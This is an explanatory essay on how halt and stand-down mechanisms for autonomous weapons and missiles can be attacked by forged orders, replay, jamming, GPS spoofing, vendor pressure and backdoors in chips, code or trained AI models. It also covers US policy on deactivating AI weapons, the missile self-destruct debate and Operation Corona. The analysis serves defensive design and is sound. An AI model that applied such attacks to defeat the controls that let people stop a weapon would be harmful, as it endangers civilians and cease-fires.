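# Military halt mechanisms under attack: forged stand-down orders, jamming and backdoors

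## What a military halt mechanism is and how an enemy can attack it

A military halt mechanism is everything an authorised person uses to stop a weapon or a force after someone has set it in motion: the order, the link that transmits it, the receiver, and the action that carries it out. The order is called a halt order, or a stand-down order when it goes to people. Commanders have always needed such orders because governments sign cease-fires, scouts mistake allies for enemies and plans go wrong. A pilot or a gunner can also see that something is wrong and hold fire without an order. An automated weapon mostly lacks this ability, so it depends more on its halt mechanism. An enemy also has a strong reason to try to trigger the mechanism.

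The usual American definition of an autonomous weapon system comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which covers any weapon system that, once activated, can select and attack targets with no further action by an operator. Usage elsewhere is looser, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) criticizes the term's lack of a settled meaning. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would widen the definition to include the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets. The scope of the definition matters for halting because mistakenly stopping the targeting software behind a fleet puts the whole fleet out of action, rather than a single drone.

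The Pentagon has fleets in mind. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new four-star headquarters for the US military's scattered drone efforts should reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027.

### The chain from decision to confirmation

If an armed drone is circling over a town, set to attack military vehicles, when news of a cease-fire arrives, six things have to go right to stop the drone from attacking.

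1. Someone with the authority to stop the drone decides to do so, relying on information that may itself be false.
2. Staff or software turn the decision into a coded order, which names the weapon and the action and carries some proof of who sent it.
3. The order travels, perhaps by cable to a ground station, then by radio or through a satellite.
4. The drone's receiver checks the order. The check should cover authentication (does the message come from the claimed sender, unaltered?) and freshness (did the sender make it for this occasion, or is it an old one sent again?).
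5. The drone acts on the order. It cannot simply stop in mid-air, so "halt" has to mean something definite: disarm, fly home, land, or destroy itself.
6. The drone reports back, and the officer learns whether the halt worked.

Designers easily neglect the last step, which is reporting back to the officer who gave the order. Without a report, the officer does not know whether to repeat the order, warn troops on the ground, or assure the other government that the attack is off. The report also has to cross the same contested airwaves as the order.

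Many weapons also have built-in stops, such as a timer, a boundary on the map, or a rule for what to do when the signal disappears. A person sets these conditions before launch, and the weapon applies them on its own during the mission, without any message.

### Radio links, keys and satellite navigation

A radio link consists of a transmitter that varies a radio wave in an agreed pattern and a receiver that picks the pattern out of the background noise. Anyone in range can listen or transmit. In open space the power that arrives falls with the square of the distance, which favours whoever is closer. If the operator is 20 km from a drone and an enemy transmitter of equal power, with a similar antenna, is 2 km from it, the enemy's signal arrives 100 times stronger. An enemy can use this advantage to jam the link, which means drowning the operator's signal in stronger noise.

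A cryptographic key is a secret number. In the simplest scheme, sender and receiver hold the same key. The sender runs the message and the key through a fixed calculation to produce a short tag, then transmits the message and tag together. The receiver repeats the calculation and checks that the tags match. An enemy without the key has to guess the tag, and a guess at a 128-bit tag has about a 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸ chance of being right. Other schemes use a pair of keys, a private one for signing orders and a public one for checking them, so a captured drone doesn't contain the key needed to forge an order. In either scheme, the tag shows who made a message but not when. A recorded order still has a valid tag if an enemy resends it, so the receiver needs a separate check that the order is new.

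Each navigation satellite broadcasts its position and the exact time, and the receiver uses the delay of each signal to calculate its distance from the satellite. Three distances are enough to fix a position, but the receiver needs a fourth satellite because its own clock is not accurate enough, and a timing error of one microsecond changes a distance by 300 metres. The satellites of the American GPS system orbit some 20,000 km up, so their signals are very faint when they arrive, and a low-power transmitter nearby can drown them out or imitate them. A drone that is meant to turn back at a boundary, or fly home when it loses contact, can do so reliably only if it has calculated its position correctly.

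### False halts and missed halts

A halt mechanism can fail in two ways. In a false halt, a force stops without an order from an authorised person, which can leave troops without cover or a city without air defence. In a missed halt, a force does not stop when an authorised person gives a genuine order, which can kill civilians or wreck a cease-fire.

Safeguards against one error tend to raise the other, and a little arithmetic makes the reason plain. Suppose a drone has one channel for halt orders. Under attack, a genuine order fails to get through 10 per cent of the time, and over a mission there is a 1 per cent chance that the receiver accepts a false one. Now add a second, independent channel with the same figures, and choose a rule:

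| Rule | Missed halt | False halt |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 10% | 1% |
| Two channels, either one can stop the drone | 1% | 1.99% |
| Two channels, both must agree | 19% | 0.01% |

The starting probabilities are invented, but the two errors would move in opposite directions for any values between zero and one. If anything, the table makes the design look better than it is, because it treats the channels as independent. An enemy may be able to block both with one jammer, or gain access to both with one stolen set of keys.

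A drone that receives no orders cannot tell whether nobody has sent one or the enemy is jamming the signal. If the drone is fail-safe, meaning that it stops or becomes harmless when something goes wrong, the enemy can cause a false halt at will by jamming it. If it is fail-operational, meaning that it carries on with its task, jamming can cause a missed halt instead. Designers therefore face a tension between stoppability and resilience. Fear of false halts is a large part of why the United States has refused to fit self-destruct devices to its operational nuclear missiles.

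The trade-off between missed halts and forged ones is steeper in some cases than in others. A more sensitive receiver or a directional antenna can reduce missed halts without making forgery much easier. An authentication tag adds only a few bytes to an order; the main problem comes later, when a unit has last month's keys and its receiver rejects a genuine order. Good components can make the trade-off less severe, but someone still has to decide what the weapon does when the evidence of a halt order is doubtful.

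### The attack routes

An enemy can attack any part of the chain. In the table below, "spoofing" means sending a signal that the receiver mistakes for one from a trusted source. A backdoor is a hidden function that lets someone other than the owner control or disable a system.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Link of the chain | Error it causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forging | Composes a halt order and passes it off as genuine | The receiver's check, or the human decision if the forgery reaches a commander | False halt |
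| Replay | Records a genuine halt order and sends it again later | The receiver's check, where it fails to test freshness | False halt |
| Triggering a built-in stop | Creates the condition on which the weapon stops by itself, for example by spoofing its position | The weapon's action | False halt |
| Jamming | Drowns the order, or the report back, in noise | The journey and the confirmation | Missed halt; false halt if the weapon stops when it loses the signal |
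| Backdoor | Uses a hidden function in a chip, a program or a trained AI model | The receiver's check or the weapon's action | Either |
| Pressure on a vendor | Threatens, bribes or legally compels a company whose service the force needs | The journey, or the software behind the weapon's action | False halt if the weapon needs the service to fight; missed halt if the order travels over it |

Cryptography defends well against the attacks in the first two rows, if the keys stay secret and the forger targets a machine. It does little against the other four. A jammer needs only power and a good position, so secret keys don't stop it. Someone who plants a backdoor needs access to a factory, a code base or a training set, probably years before the war. Pressuring a vendor may take no technical skill, and the Starlink cut-off of 2026 shows how much a force can depend on a company's satellite service.

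An enemy can also combine routes of attack. If the enemy jams only the report sent back to the commander, the commander cannot be sure that a successful halt worked. The enemy can also forge that report to persuade the commander that a failed halt succeeded.

### Who would attack, and why

The obvious attacker is an enemy who wants the force to stop at a decisive moment. The first successful false halt alerts the owner, who will then change keys, patch software or pull the weapon from service, so the attack is most useful if the enemy saves it for the opening of an offensive. Years without an incident are therefore weak evidence that a halt mechanism is secure.

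Other attackers want the fighting to go on. A militia that stands to lose from a cease-fire, or a foreign government that profits from the war, gains when a halt fails, especially if people are killed after the cease-fire was due to begin. Gallego (2026), a US senator, raised a related worry in a letter about the revision of Directive 3000.09. An accident with an autonomous weapon could lead a host country to restrict American basing or overflight rights, and the senator argues that this makes foreign adversaries more likely to trigger accidents deliberately by manipulating hastily fielded systems. If so, an enemy has a motive to make a weapon malfunction even where the military damage is trivial. This argument is based on incentives and does not depend on any known case.

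An officer or technician with valid keys can send an illegitimate halt order that passes every authentication check, because it comes from a trusted sender. The same person can also withhold a genuine order. Insiders may do either because of bribery, blackmail or conviction, and they may withhold an order because they sincerely believe the halt is a mistake.

In the first hours, the owner may not know whether any of these people were involved. The Department of Defense directive's definition of "failure" lists human error, software faults and degraded communications alongside jamming, spoofing, decoys and supply chain infiltration. This grouping is sensible because they can all look identical to the operator.

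### What present policy requires

Under Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense must build AI systems that it can disengage or deactivate if they show unintended behaviour once deployed. Operators must have clear procedures for deactivating a system and transparent feedback on its status. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or obtain further input from an operator.

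Designers must include anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in proportion to the harm that an unintended engagement or an unauthorised party could do. Systems that use AI must withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing, and testers must try weapons against adversaries who adapt and use realistic countermeasures. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive this in cases of urgent military need. A weapon needs a new review if the expected enemy countermeasures change so much that it falls outside its earlier approval.

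The directive leaves several gaps in how halt orders are handled. Its deactivation clause covers unintended behaviour, but a drone that attacks on the morning of a cease-fire may be behaving as its designers intended. It has no specific rule for a lost link. It does not cover unarmed platforms, including relay drones that carry halt orders to armed ones. It also does not require every autonomous weapon to have an operator who can interrupt it. "Operator-supervised" weapons, which let someone step in before unacceptable damage occurs, are only one of the classes it allows. A defence official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the text does not guarantee this. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which an operator might exercise entirely before launch.

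The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, and it expressly rejects the safest course of "never engaging targets". A wrongful attack therefore counts directly in this measure of risk, while a wrongful stop counts only if it prevents the mission from meeting its objectives.

The 2023 text may soon be replaced. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and ordered yearly reviews after that. No published update has come to light as of early December 2026, though the department may have issued one without releasing it. Until a new text appears, designers have to work from the 2023 version together with the memorandum.

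The memorandum places more emphasis on resilience. It requires national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can, without the federal government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that forces depend on. A contract may restrain a vendor but not an enemy, so agencies must rely on "other means" to stop an adversary. The memorandum also requires that systems be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Stopping the system presumably counts as corrective action, though the definition does not mention it.

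Congress may go further in requiring ways to stop autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a committee draft of the annual defence act, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished marking up on 10 June. The draft would require methods for intervention or termination and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, write the directive's review process into law, and create a repository of failures and near misses. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still pressing Congress over the act's contents in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

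Rules also need staff to carry them out. The directive relies on a separate Pentagon plan for responsible AI. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reported that congressional auditors found 29 of the plan's 64 efforts incomplete in April 2026. In February, the office in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Outsiders can hardly check individual weapons because the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive, as DefenseScoop noted in *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

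NATO's 2021 artificial intelligence strategy makes the same two demands. Its principle of governability calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour, and it also calls on allies to protect their AI from interference, manipulation and sabotage. The wording closely follows the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles, so the agreement is weaker evidence of independent judgment than it seems. Neither the strategy nor the directive sets a numerical limit on how often a weapon may stop without orders or fail to stop when ordered, so the people who design and approve each weapon have to set one themselves.

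## Deciding whether to have a remote halt: the missile self-destruct debate

Before setting such limits, a designer has to decide whether the weapon should obey a halt order after launch. For decades the United States has refused to give its operational nuclear missiles a remote halt, which is triggered by a message sent to the weapon in flight. Critics of this refusal have worked out an alternative in some detail. The arguments on both sides also apply to drones and other conventional weapons, though their relative importance differs.

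### Test missiles and operational missiles

A missile on a test flight commonly carries a command-destruct system, a radio receiver wired to explosives on the airframe. If the missile strays, a range safety officer on the ground sends a signal that blows it up. The physicist Sherman Frankel mentions two cases in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990). An officer destroyed the space shuttle Challenger's boosters after the shuttle exploded in 1986, and another came within seconds of destroying a Trident II submarine missile on its third test.

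Operational missiles have no such device, although they are otherwise much like test missiles. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the United States picks four Minuteman III missiles, its land-based intercontinental type, at random from the stockpile each year for testing. Engineers could presumably fit a destruct system to any missile in the stockpile. Yet nobody can recall or deactivate an American nuclear missile after launch, as the retired Marine general John Allen and the technology executive Peter Levin complained in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (IEEE Spectrum, 2024).

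On a test range, a false halt wastes one missile, while a missed halt may let it fall on a town. In a nuclear war, a false halt could destroy the force meant to retaliate, and an enemy who expected to cause this might be more willing to attack.

Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, did accept recall for its bombers. In 1958 President Eisenhower approved a system called Positive Control. Bombers could take off in a crisis and circle at "failsafe" points in the Arctic until they received an order to attack or return, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that gets government records declassified. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* reported that the failsafe point changed with every mission. A bomber recalled by a false order can be sent out again, unlike a missile that self-destructs on one.

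### Why Strategic Air Command refused

The usual source for SAC's reasons is Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013), a history of American nuclear accidents. In a passage that Allen and Levin quote, Schlosser writes that SAC rejected destruct devices on operational missiles because the Soviets might find a way to set them all off in flight. This is Schlosser's summary, not SAC's wording.

Allen and Levin also quote a remark from Schlosser's book by General Thomas Power, an early SAC commander, about a "fail-disable potential" that would let agents "dud" the weapon. They present it as an objection to any recall or self-destruct mechanism, but the quotation does not describe the device that way. Power also opposed coded locks on nuclear weapons, and his remark could equally refer to those. The National Security Archive's *New History of Nuclear Weapons Control (and Lack Thereof)* (2013)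 reproduces a sample of the documents behind the book, but Power's statement is not among them. Schlosser's sentence is therefore a safer source for SAC's refusal than Power's remark.

The argument against a remote self-destruct device is serious. Attackers could steal its codes or send its receiver a false signal. Every missile would probably carry the same model, so one flaw could disable hundreds of weapons on the same day. Ordinary breakdowns are unlikely to do that, because they affect missiles more or less independently.

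But SAC was not a neutral judge of the balance. The military resisted most devices that might delay a launch, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, recalled that SAC set the locks on the missiles to all zeros because it worried less about unauthorised launches than about safeguards interfering with wartime orders. *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence* reprints his account, which the Air Force later disputed. According to a history published by the National Security Archive (2022), the Navy let local commanders hold a removable part for some shipboard weapons, but considered this "intolerable" for submarine missiles because it would reduce readiness. An organisation with these priorities would probably have refused a destruct device even if the risk of enemy misuse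 had been small.

### Stopping missiles before they leave

The main alternative to a remote halt is better control before launch. The U.S. Air Force's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961) examined the first Minuteman missiles, which the Air Force planned to deploy in squadrons of 50. It recommended a separate launch-enable system that would keep each missile disabled until an order arrived over a different network from the one carrying launch commands. The same system could interrupt a salvo if the war plan was found to be wrong or the first missile or two had launched by accident, but it could not stop missiles already in the air.

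Some of the committee's reasoning applies to any halt mechanism. Launch crews could already cancel a launch order with an inhibit order, but this left the missiles ready to fire on one more order from another control centre. The committee wanted the system to reset itself after a short delay, and it wanted to prevent any one officer from blocking a launch permanently. A halt that expires limits what a disloyal insider can do, but it may also expire before a real emergency is over.

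The U.S. Air Force committee also considered posting someone with a cut-off switch beside every silo, which by one estimate would have doubled the missile's operating cost over five years. Moving the switches further away would have let one officer control 10 missiles, or a wing commander 150, but the committee warned that each step away made sabotage easier. A remote halt for missiles in flight would put the switch much further away still.

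The decision on coded locks for the missiles took longer. *Permissive link for Minuteman*, a U.S. Department of Defense memorandum of 10 August 1963, put off a decision until officials had considered a feasibility report. These locks, called permissive action links, ensure that having a weapon is not enough to be able to use it. In 1990, thousands of nuclear weapons on American naval vessels still had no such locks, and Frankel proposed a remote halt partly to cover that gap.

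### Frankel's design, from launch to destruction

In Frankel's system, the owner first detects its own launch. Early-warning satellites can detect the infrared glow of rocket exhausts from American launches as well as foreign ones. Radar near the missile field, sensors beside the silos and circuits in the launch control centre would provide independent reports. A cruise missile is too cool for the satellites to detect, so it would carry a small transmitter to signal its launch, perhaps after a delay so that the signal did not reveal where the missile was launched.

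The report goes to a control centre, where someone has to decide whether the launch was authorised. Frankel gives this decision to the people who may order a launch, since only they can say what counts as unauthorised. If they delegate launch authority to a lower level in a crisis, they must delegate destruct authority with it. At any level without launch authority, different people must control launching and destroying, so that a rogue crew cannot veto the destruction of its own missile.

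The centre then sends the missile's destruct code through a satellite. Two or three satellites in geosynchronous orbit, which matches the Earth's rotation, would cover most flight paths. Each missile has its own code, a random string of 32 ones and zeros, and its receiver compares the incoming string with a stored copy. Because the codes are random, someone who intercepts one can't use it to work out another, and resending it has no effect once its missile has blown up. A modern design would use an authentication tag instead but could keep the rest of the scheme.

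Frankel argues that disarming the warhead, the cheapest way to make the missile harmless, is not enough on its own. The country under the flight path would still see a missile coming and might retaliate before it landed, so the destruction has to be visible. Conventional explosives could break up the warhead's re-entry vehicle, but a cheat could stage an explosion that left the warhead intact. A very small nuclear detonation near the top of the missile's path would give off X-rays that the other side's satellites could detect. The owner would also tell the other government the missile's position, time and trajectory, so that it knew where to look. A cruise missile could instead turn towards an empty stretch of ocean, climb to where radar could see it and switch on a beacon.

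### The transmitter and the odds of a lucky guess

Frankel's estimate of the transmitter power starts from the natural noise in the missile's receiver. The required power is

P = 100 × kTB × 4πR² / (G × A)

Here kTB is the noise power, the product of Boltzmann's constant k, a temperature T of 300 kelvin and a bandwidth B of 160 cycles per second. R is the distance, which Frankel rounds up to 42,000 km. G is the 158-fold gain from a 40-centimetre dish that concentrates the beam on the Earth, and A is the effective area of the missile's antenna, about 8 square centimetres. The factor of 100 includes a factor of ten to make the signal ten times stronger than the noise, which is enough for good reception, and another factor of ten for losses. The required transmitter power is about 12 watts, roughly that of a household LED bulb. This would be enough to send 50 different codes six times each within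 ten minutes, with long gaps between them, but the calculation does not allow for an enemy jammer.

An enemy trying to guess a missile's destruct code faces 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possibilities. If the receiver allows 100 attempts, the chance of success is roughly 2 in 100 million. A broadcast guess reaches every missile in flight, so against 1,000 missiles the chance of destroying at least one rises, but only to about 1 in 43,000. Even with no limit on attempts, trying every code would take 27 years if the receiver takes in 160 bits a second, because it could receive only five codes a second.

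The limit on attempts can also cause missed halts. If the receiver shuts off after 100 wrong codes, someone who wants the missile to arrive can send 100 wrong codes and block the real one. The limit adds little protection against false halts when the receiver is this slow.

These odds cover only guessing. The U.S. Air Force committee had already objected to the tiny failure probabilities in the Minuteman specifications, arguing that the chance of having overlooked the worst kind of failure was much larger. The same objection applies here, because a spy, a wiring error or a tampered chip is far more likely to defeat the system than a lucky guess.

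### Protecting the codes from spies

To protect against espionage, Frankel first proposes distributing the codes. A missile field would hold codes only for its own missiles, so a spy there could threaten just a small part of the force. Higher headquarters need codes for more missiles, so they would divide the codes into groups and store each group at a separate hardened site.

The codes also have to change from time to time, which means sending new ones between the missile and the control centre. Frankel would mask each new code with a one-time pad, a random key of the same length that both ends already hold. The sender transmits a 1 where a digit of the code matches the corresponding digit of the key, and a 0 otherwise. For example, the code 011010 and the key 110110 give 010011. The receiver applies the same rule with the same key to recover 011010, while an eavesdropper without the key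 learns nothing about the code.

A single code can also be split among several centres in an n-of-m scheme, where any n of the m parts are enough to rebuild it. If any three of five centres can order destruction, a thief has to rob three, and an enemy who wants to prevent a genuine halt also has to silence three. Suppose each centre independently has a 10 per cent chance of being robbed and a 10 per cent chance of being out of contact. The chances of a false halt and of a missed halt then each fall from 10 per cent with one centre to about 0.9 per cent with five. These figures are invented, but they show that extra centres can reduce both errors together, which two channels cannot do. The gain disappears if the parts are combined in one room before transmission. Frankel's alternative avoids this by sending them through different stations and combining them inside the missile, but it requires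 more complicated equipment on board.

### The disable code

None of this eliminates the risk of espionage, and the former national security adviser McGeorge Bundy told Frankel that a president would want to hear that there was no risk. Frankel proposed a second code that would permanently turn off the missile's destruct receiver. The remote halt would stay active in peacetime and in a crisis. Once leaders had irrevocably chosen war, the control centre could send the disable code just before or after an authorised launch. Nobody could turn the receiver back on remotely, so stolen destruct codes would then be useless.

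The disable code protects against a false halt by giving up the halt itself, at a time when it may be badly needed. Leaders who send the code believe that the launch is right, and if they are wrong, they will find out afterwards. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. Allen and Levin observe that if the Soviet Union had launched in response, its commanders would have realised their mistake within minutes. If they had already sent the disable code, they could not have halted the missiles.

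Frankel saw part of this problem and ruled out using the disable code in a launch on warning, which is ordered before any enemy warhead has landed. But the destruct codes then stay live during that launch, and a spy may have stolen them. An owner cannot keep the power to recall a missile and be immune to stolen destruct codes at the same time. The disable code also has to reach the missile, possibly over damaged wartime links, and it is one more secret to protect. A rogue commander who had it could make an unauthorised launch unstoppable, so Frankel would keep it higher in the chain of command than the launch codes.

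The loss is smaller if the centre disables the halt on each missile only after that missile's authorised launch. Even so, the disable code best suits launches that the owner is sure never to regret. It would suit armed drones poorly, because an army that switched off their remote halt for an offensive could not stop drones already flying when a cease-fire came.

### Complexity, insiders and gamblers

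Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that they disliked remote destruction mainly because it would make their missiles more complicated and less reliable. They disliked permissive action links even more. Frankel replied that a destruct system leaves the commander free to fire and acts only after launch. This may make officers more willing to accept the device, but it does not address the engineering complaint. An extra receiver and an explosive charge can fail without enemy interference, and only testing can show how often. Frankel also concedes that locks on naval weapons would cost much less.

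Insiders are harder to guard against. Splitting the codes and giving launch and destruct duties to different people protects against one disloyal officer, but much less against a conspiracy or a hidden fault in the missile's electronics. Strategic Air Command's argument still holds here, because a shared fault could bypass every code in the system.

Another objection is that a president who can recall a missile may be readier to launch one as a threat. Frankel thought that forty years of nuclear history made this unrealistic. That history is weak evidence, since no leader in those years could recall a missile. The bombers are a closer precedent, and the ability to recall them made it acceptable to send them towards the Soviet Union before anyone had decided to attack.

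### The 1971 agreement and later revivals

The United States and the Soviet Union had already promised to try to stop a stray weapon. Their Accidents Agreement of 30 September 1971 requires each side to notify the other at once of an unexplained incident that could lead to nuclear war. Under Article 2, the side whose weapon is involved must also "make every effort to take necessary measures to render harmless or destroy such weapon". Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, later described this as an obligation to make every feasible effort.

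Frankel argued that the article made little sense without a way to destroy a missile in flight. Its wording, however, requires an effort only once an accident has happened, and does not expressly require either party to install equipment beforehand. Still, a government that chooses not to fit a destruct device makes the most useful effort impossible. Frankel searched Air Force and contractor archives and asked former officials, including the former defence secretary Robert McNamara, but found no official study of the option. A secret study may exist, but if none does, the United States took on the duty without examining the obvious way to fulfil it.

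The idea has returned several times. StrategyPage's *Strategic Weapons* (2001) reported that in 2001 the former senator Sam Nunn proposed that the United States, Russia and other countries fit self-destruct devices to their missiles. He argued that these would be cheaper and more effective than missile defences against an accidental or unauthorised launch. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a supersonic missile into Pakistan, which the National Security Archive cites as a warning of how a wider conflict could start.

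Allen and Levin want a one-way radio link in Sentinel, the planned successor to Minuteman III. An intercontinental missile's engines burn for about five minutes, and it could receive an abort order while it coasts for the next 20 to 25. Hot gas around the warhead then blocks radio during re-entry, leaving at most a few seconds for an order to arrive before detonation. Allen and Levin argue that officials have grossly underestimated how well engineers can now protect such a link. Cryptography has improved since SAC's refusal, but their argument depends on nobody having tampered with the missile's electronics, and a hidden fault there is the modern form of what SAC feared. They would also let a president abort an authorised launch after a reconciliation, which rules out Frankel's disable code.

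### Questions for any given weapon

A remote halt is worth having if

p × s × H > f × D + C

where p is the chance of a launch that the owner will want to stop, s the chance that the halt works in time, and H the harm this prevents. On the other side, f is the chance that an enemy triggers the halt, D the damage if that happens, and C the cost of the system, including weapons that fail because of the added parts. For nuclear missiles, p and f are guesses and both H and D are enormous, so the formula cannot settle the dispute. For a drone, trials and past operations can narrow most of the terms. These questions help to estimate them:

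1. How much time passes between launch and harm, and could the owner discover a mistake and act on it within that time? A drone may circle for hours, while an artillery rocket lands in a minute or two.
2. Can the owner undo a false halt? Sending a drone home costs far less than blowing it up.
3. Could one stolen secret or one shared fault stop the whole force? If so, D is the loss of the force and not of one weapon.
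4. Would a lock or a second approval before launch prevent the same mistakes more cheaply? It cannot help if the likeliest reason to stop is news that arrives after launch, such as a cease-fire.
5. How many insiders would have to conspire to send a false order, and how many to block a genuine one?
6. Can the people in danger see that the halt has worked, soon enough to hold their own fire?
7. If the owner can turn the halt off, who may do so, and which mistakes would then be impossible to stop?

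## Guarding people against forged orders by voice and video

Many halt orders go to people, such as a pilot, a battery commander or a drone operator, rather than to a missile's receiver, which only has to check a code. People tend to obey a familiar voice that gives a plausible order in the right jargon. Britain exploited this tendency in autumn 1943 against the German crews who hunted its bombers at night.

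### How Operation Corona worked

German night fighters depended on ground controllers, who broadcast a running commentary on where the bombers were and seemed to be heading. The RAF had listened to this traffic for years from a chain of stations headquartered at West Kingsdown in Kent. Corona began as a plan for a powerful jammer, according to the Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*, a chapter of the official history of Canada's air force. The planners then realised that the transmitters could carry a German voice instead of noise.

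Rugby Radio Station's *Top Secret* describes how large transmitters at Rugby and Leafield stood by during each raid. When a German controller came on the air, Kingsdown noted the frequency and passed it on, and Rugby had less than two minutes to tune a transmitter to it. Rugby first transmitted at just enough power for a checking station to confirm the tuning, and went to full power only when the speakers at Kingsdown were ready. The signal was then strong enough for German crews to mistake it for their own controller's.

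Austin explains in *Operation Corona* that many of the speakers were Jewish refugees from Germany, who had no foreign accent to give them away. They also had to correctly use the Luftwaffe's code words and procedures, which eavesdroppers had pieced together over three years.

West's *RAF Bomber Command, “Y” Service (B.26 Group)*, a memoir by one of Kingsdown's listeners, gives the fullest list of what they broadcast. They contradicted the real controllers' orders, gave false tuning counts to stop fighters from becoming operational, and warned of nonexistent fog so that crews would land. They also read poetry and relayed Hitler's speeches. SMU's *Operation Corona* adds orders to land immediately, move to another patrol area and follow a false course.

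A forged order to land is a forged halt order. A false fog warning has the same effect, and a pilot who would question an order to stop may accept a weather report that makes landing the only sensible choice. A force that authenticates only its orders can still be deceived by false information of this kind.

### Kassel and Ludwigshafen

Corona was first used during the raid on Kassel on the night of 22/23 October 1943. A false controller, speaking from Kent, tried to persuade the German fighter pilots that the target was Frankfurt, where a few dozen aircraft were making a diversion. The real controller lost his temper and swore. The false controller told the pilots, "The Englishman is now swearing," and the German controller shouted back that he was the one swearing, not the Englishman.

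The confusion did not last, because German fighters were shadowing the bombers, some radars could now detect aircraft despite the metal foil the RAF dropped to hide them, and the controllers recognised the target as soon as bombs fell on it. By the end of the night, the controllers had directed 193 fighters to Kassel. Bomber Command lost 43 of 569 aircraft.

On 17/18 November, 83 bombers attacked Ludwigshafen and only one failed to return. The usual explanation is that false instructions from England made most of the fighters land early. Other raids of that autumn make this less convincing:

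| Night, 1943 | Target | Bombers | Loss rate | Corona in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29/30 September | Bochum | 352 | 2.6% | No |
| 1/2 October | Hagen | Smaller force, all Lancasters | 0.8% | No |
| 2/3 October | Munich | Smaller force, all Lancasters | 2.7% | No |
| 7/8 October | Stuttgart | Smaller force, all Lancasters | 1.2% | No |
| 22/23 October | Kassel | 569 | 7.6% | Yes |
| 17/18 November | Ludwigshafen | 83 | 1.2% | Yes |
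| 18/19 November | Mannheim and Ludwigshafen | 395 | 5.8% | Yes |

Small raids were losing few aircraft before Corona existed. At Bochum the German controllers deceived themselves when one announced that bombs were falling near Bremen, 120 miles from the real target, and overruled a colleague who tried to correct him. But R. V. Jones, the RAF's pioneer of electronic intelligence, had already judged that losses there stayed low mainly because the raid took less than half an hour, so most of the bombers had gone by the time the controllers recovered. The same could explain the low losses at Ludwigshafen. The bombers there also aimed by radar and dropped no coloured markers, which gave fighter crews less to steer by.

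The following night the RAF returned to the area and lost 23 of 395 aircraft. Corona was presumably running, since it was used on every raid from 3 November, according to the station's history. The force was larger and included the vulnerable Stirlings, so this comparison is also imperfect.

Luck could also have produced the Ludwigshafen result. Between early August and mid-November, Bomber Command lost 3.5 per cent of its night sorties. At that rate, if losses were independent of each other, a force of 83 aircraft would lose one or none about one time in five. Losses tend to cluster on bad nights, so nearly loss-free nights are more common than this estimate suggests.

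Bad weather is a poor explanation for why the German fighters missed the main force. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Bombs on Reich* (1943), a newspaper report from that week, reports that many German squadrons were in the air and that conditions were reasonably good for interception. The fighters dropped their flares over Ludwigshafen only after the last bomber had left. False orders could have delayed them, but so could a wrong guess about the target. Corona probably helped that night, though nobody can say how much without German records of which crews landed and on whose instructions.

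### Women controllers and music

A warning about forged orders can be forged as easily as the orders themselves. The German controllers first tried telling their crews to beware of another voice. The operators at Kingsdown then gave the same warning, telling the crews to ignore the Englishman who was trying to confuse them.

When a Lancaster carrying a German-speaking jamming operator came down over Berlin, the Luftwaffe concluded that the false voices came from the bombers. It next put women on the microphones, reasoning correctly that the RAF would not send women on such flights. The RAF had expected this and had German-speaking women ready at Kingsdown. West recalls one exchange in which both women began to laugh and had to stop transmitting, so the impersonation took the real controller off the air even if it persuaded nobody.

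The Germans also used music when sending orders. West mentions musical codes that sent German aircraft to emergency landing grounds. The War Illustrated's *Now It Can Be Told!* (1946) describes a continuous music programme that stopped suddenly for a curt spoken order. The Germans adopted this second method to get past British airborne jamming, not to expose Corona. Like a voice, a tune is weak proof of identity because anyone who has heard it can play it back.

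The Germans also used this method in North Africa, where they often gave Allied troops on short-range radio conflicting orders in excellent English, sometimes in a voice much like that of someone the troops knew. Tactical and Technical Trends' *German Radio Tactics* (1943), a US War Department bulletin, adds that the callers often knew American officers by name. The best remedy it offered was to change frequency, which helps until the enemy finds the new one. When the Luftwaffe's patrols changed frequency every fifth day, in an order that proved to be random, the listeners at Kingsdown found them again each time by searching.

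All these countermeasures changed something the enemy could hear. Voice, accent, names and jargon can suggest who is speaking, but they don't authenticate the speaker, because a patient listener can copy them all. The receiver has to ask for something the enemy can't learn by listening.

### Distrust as a cause of missed halts

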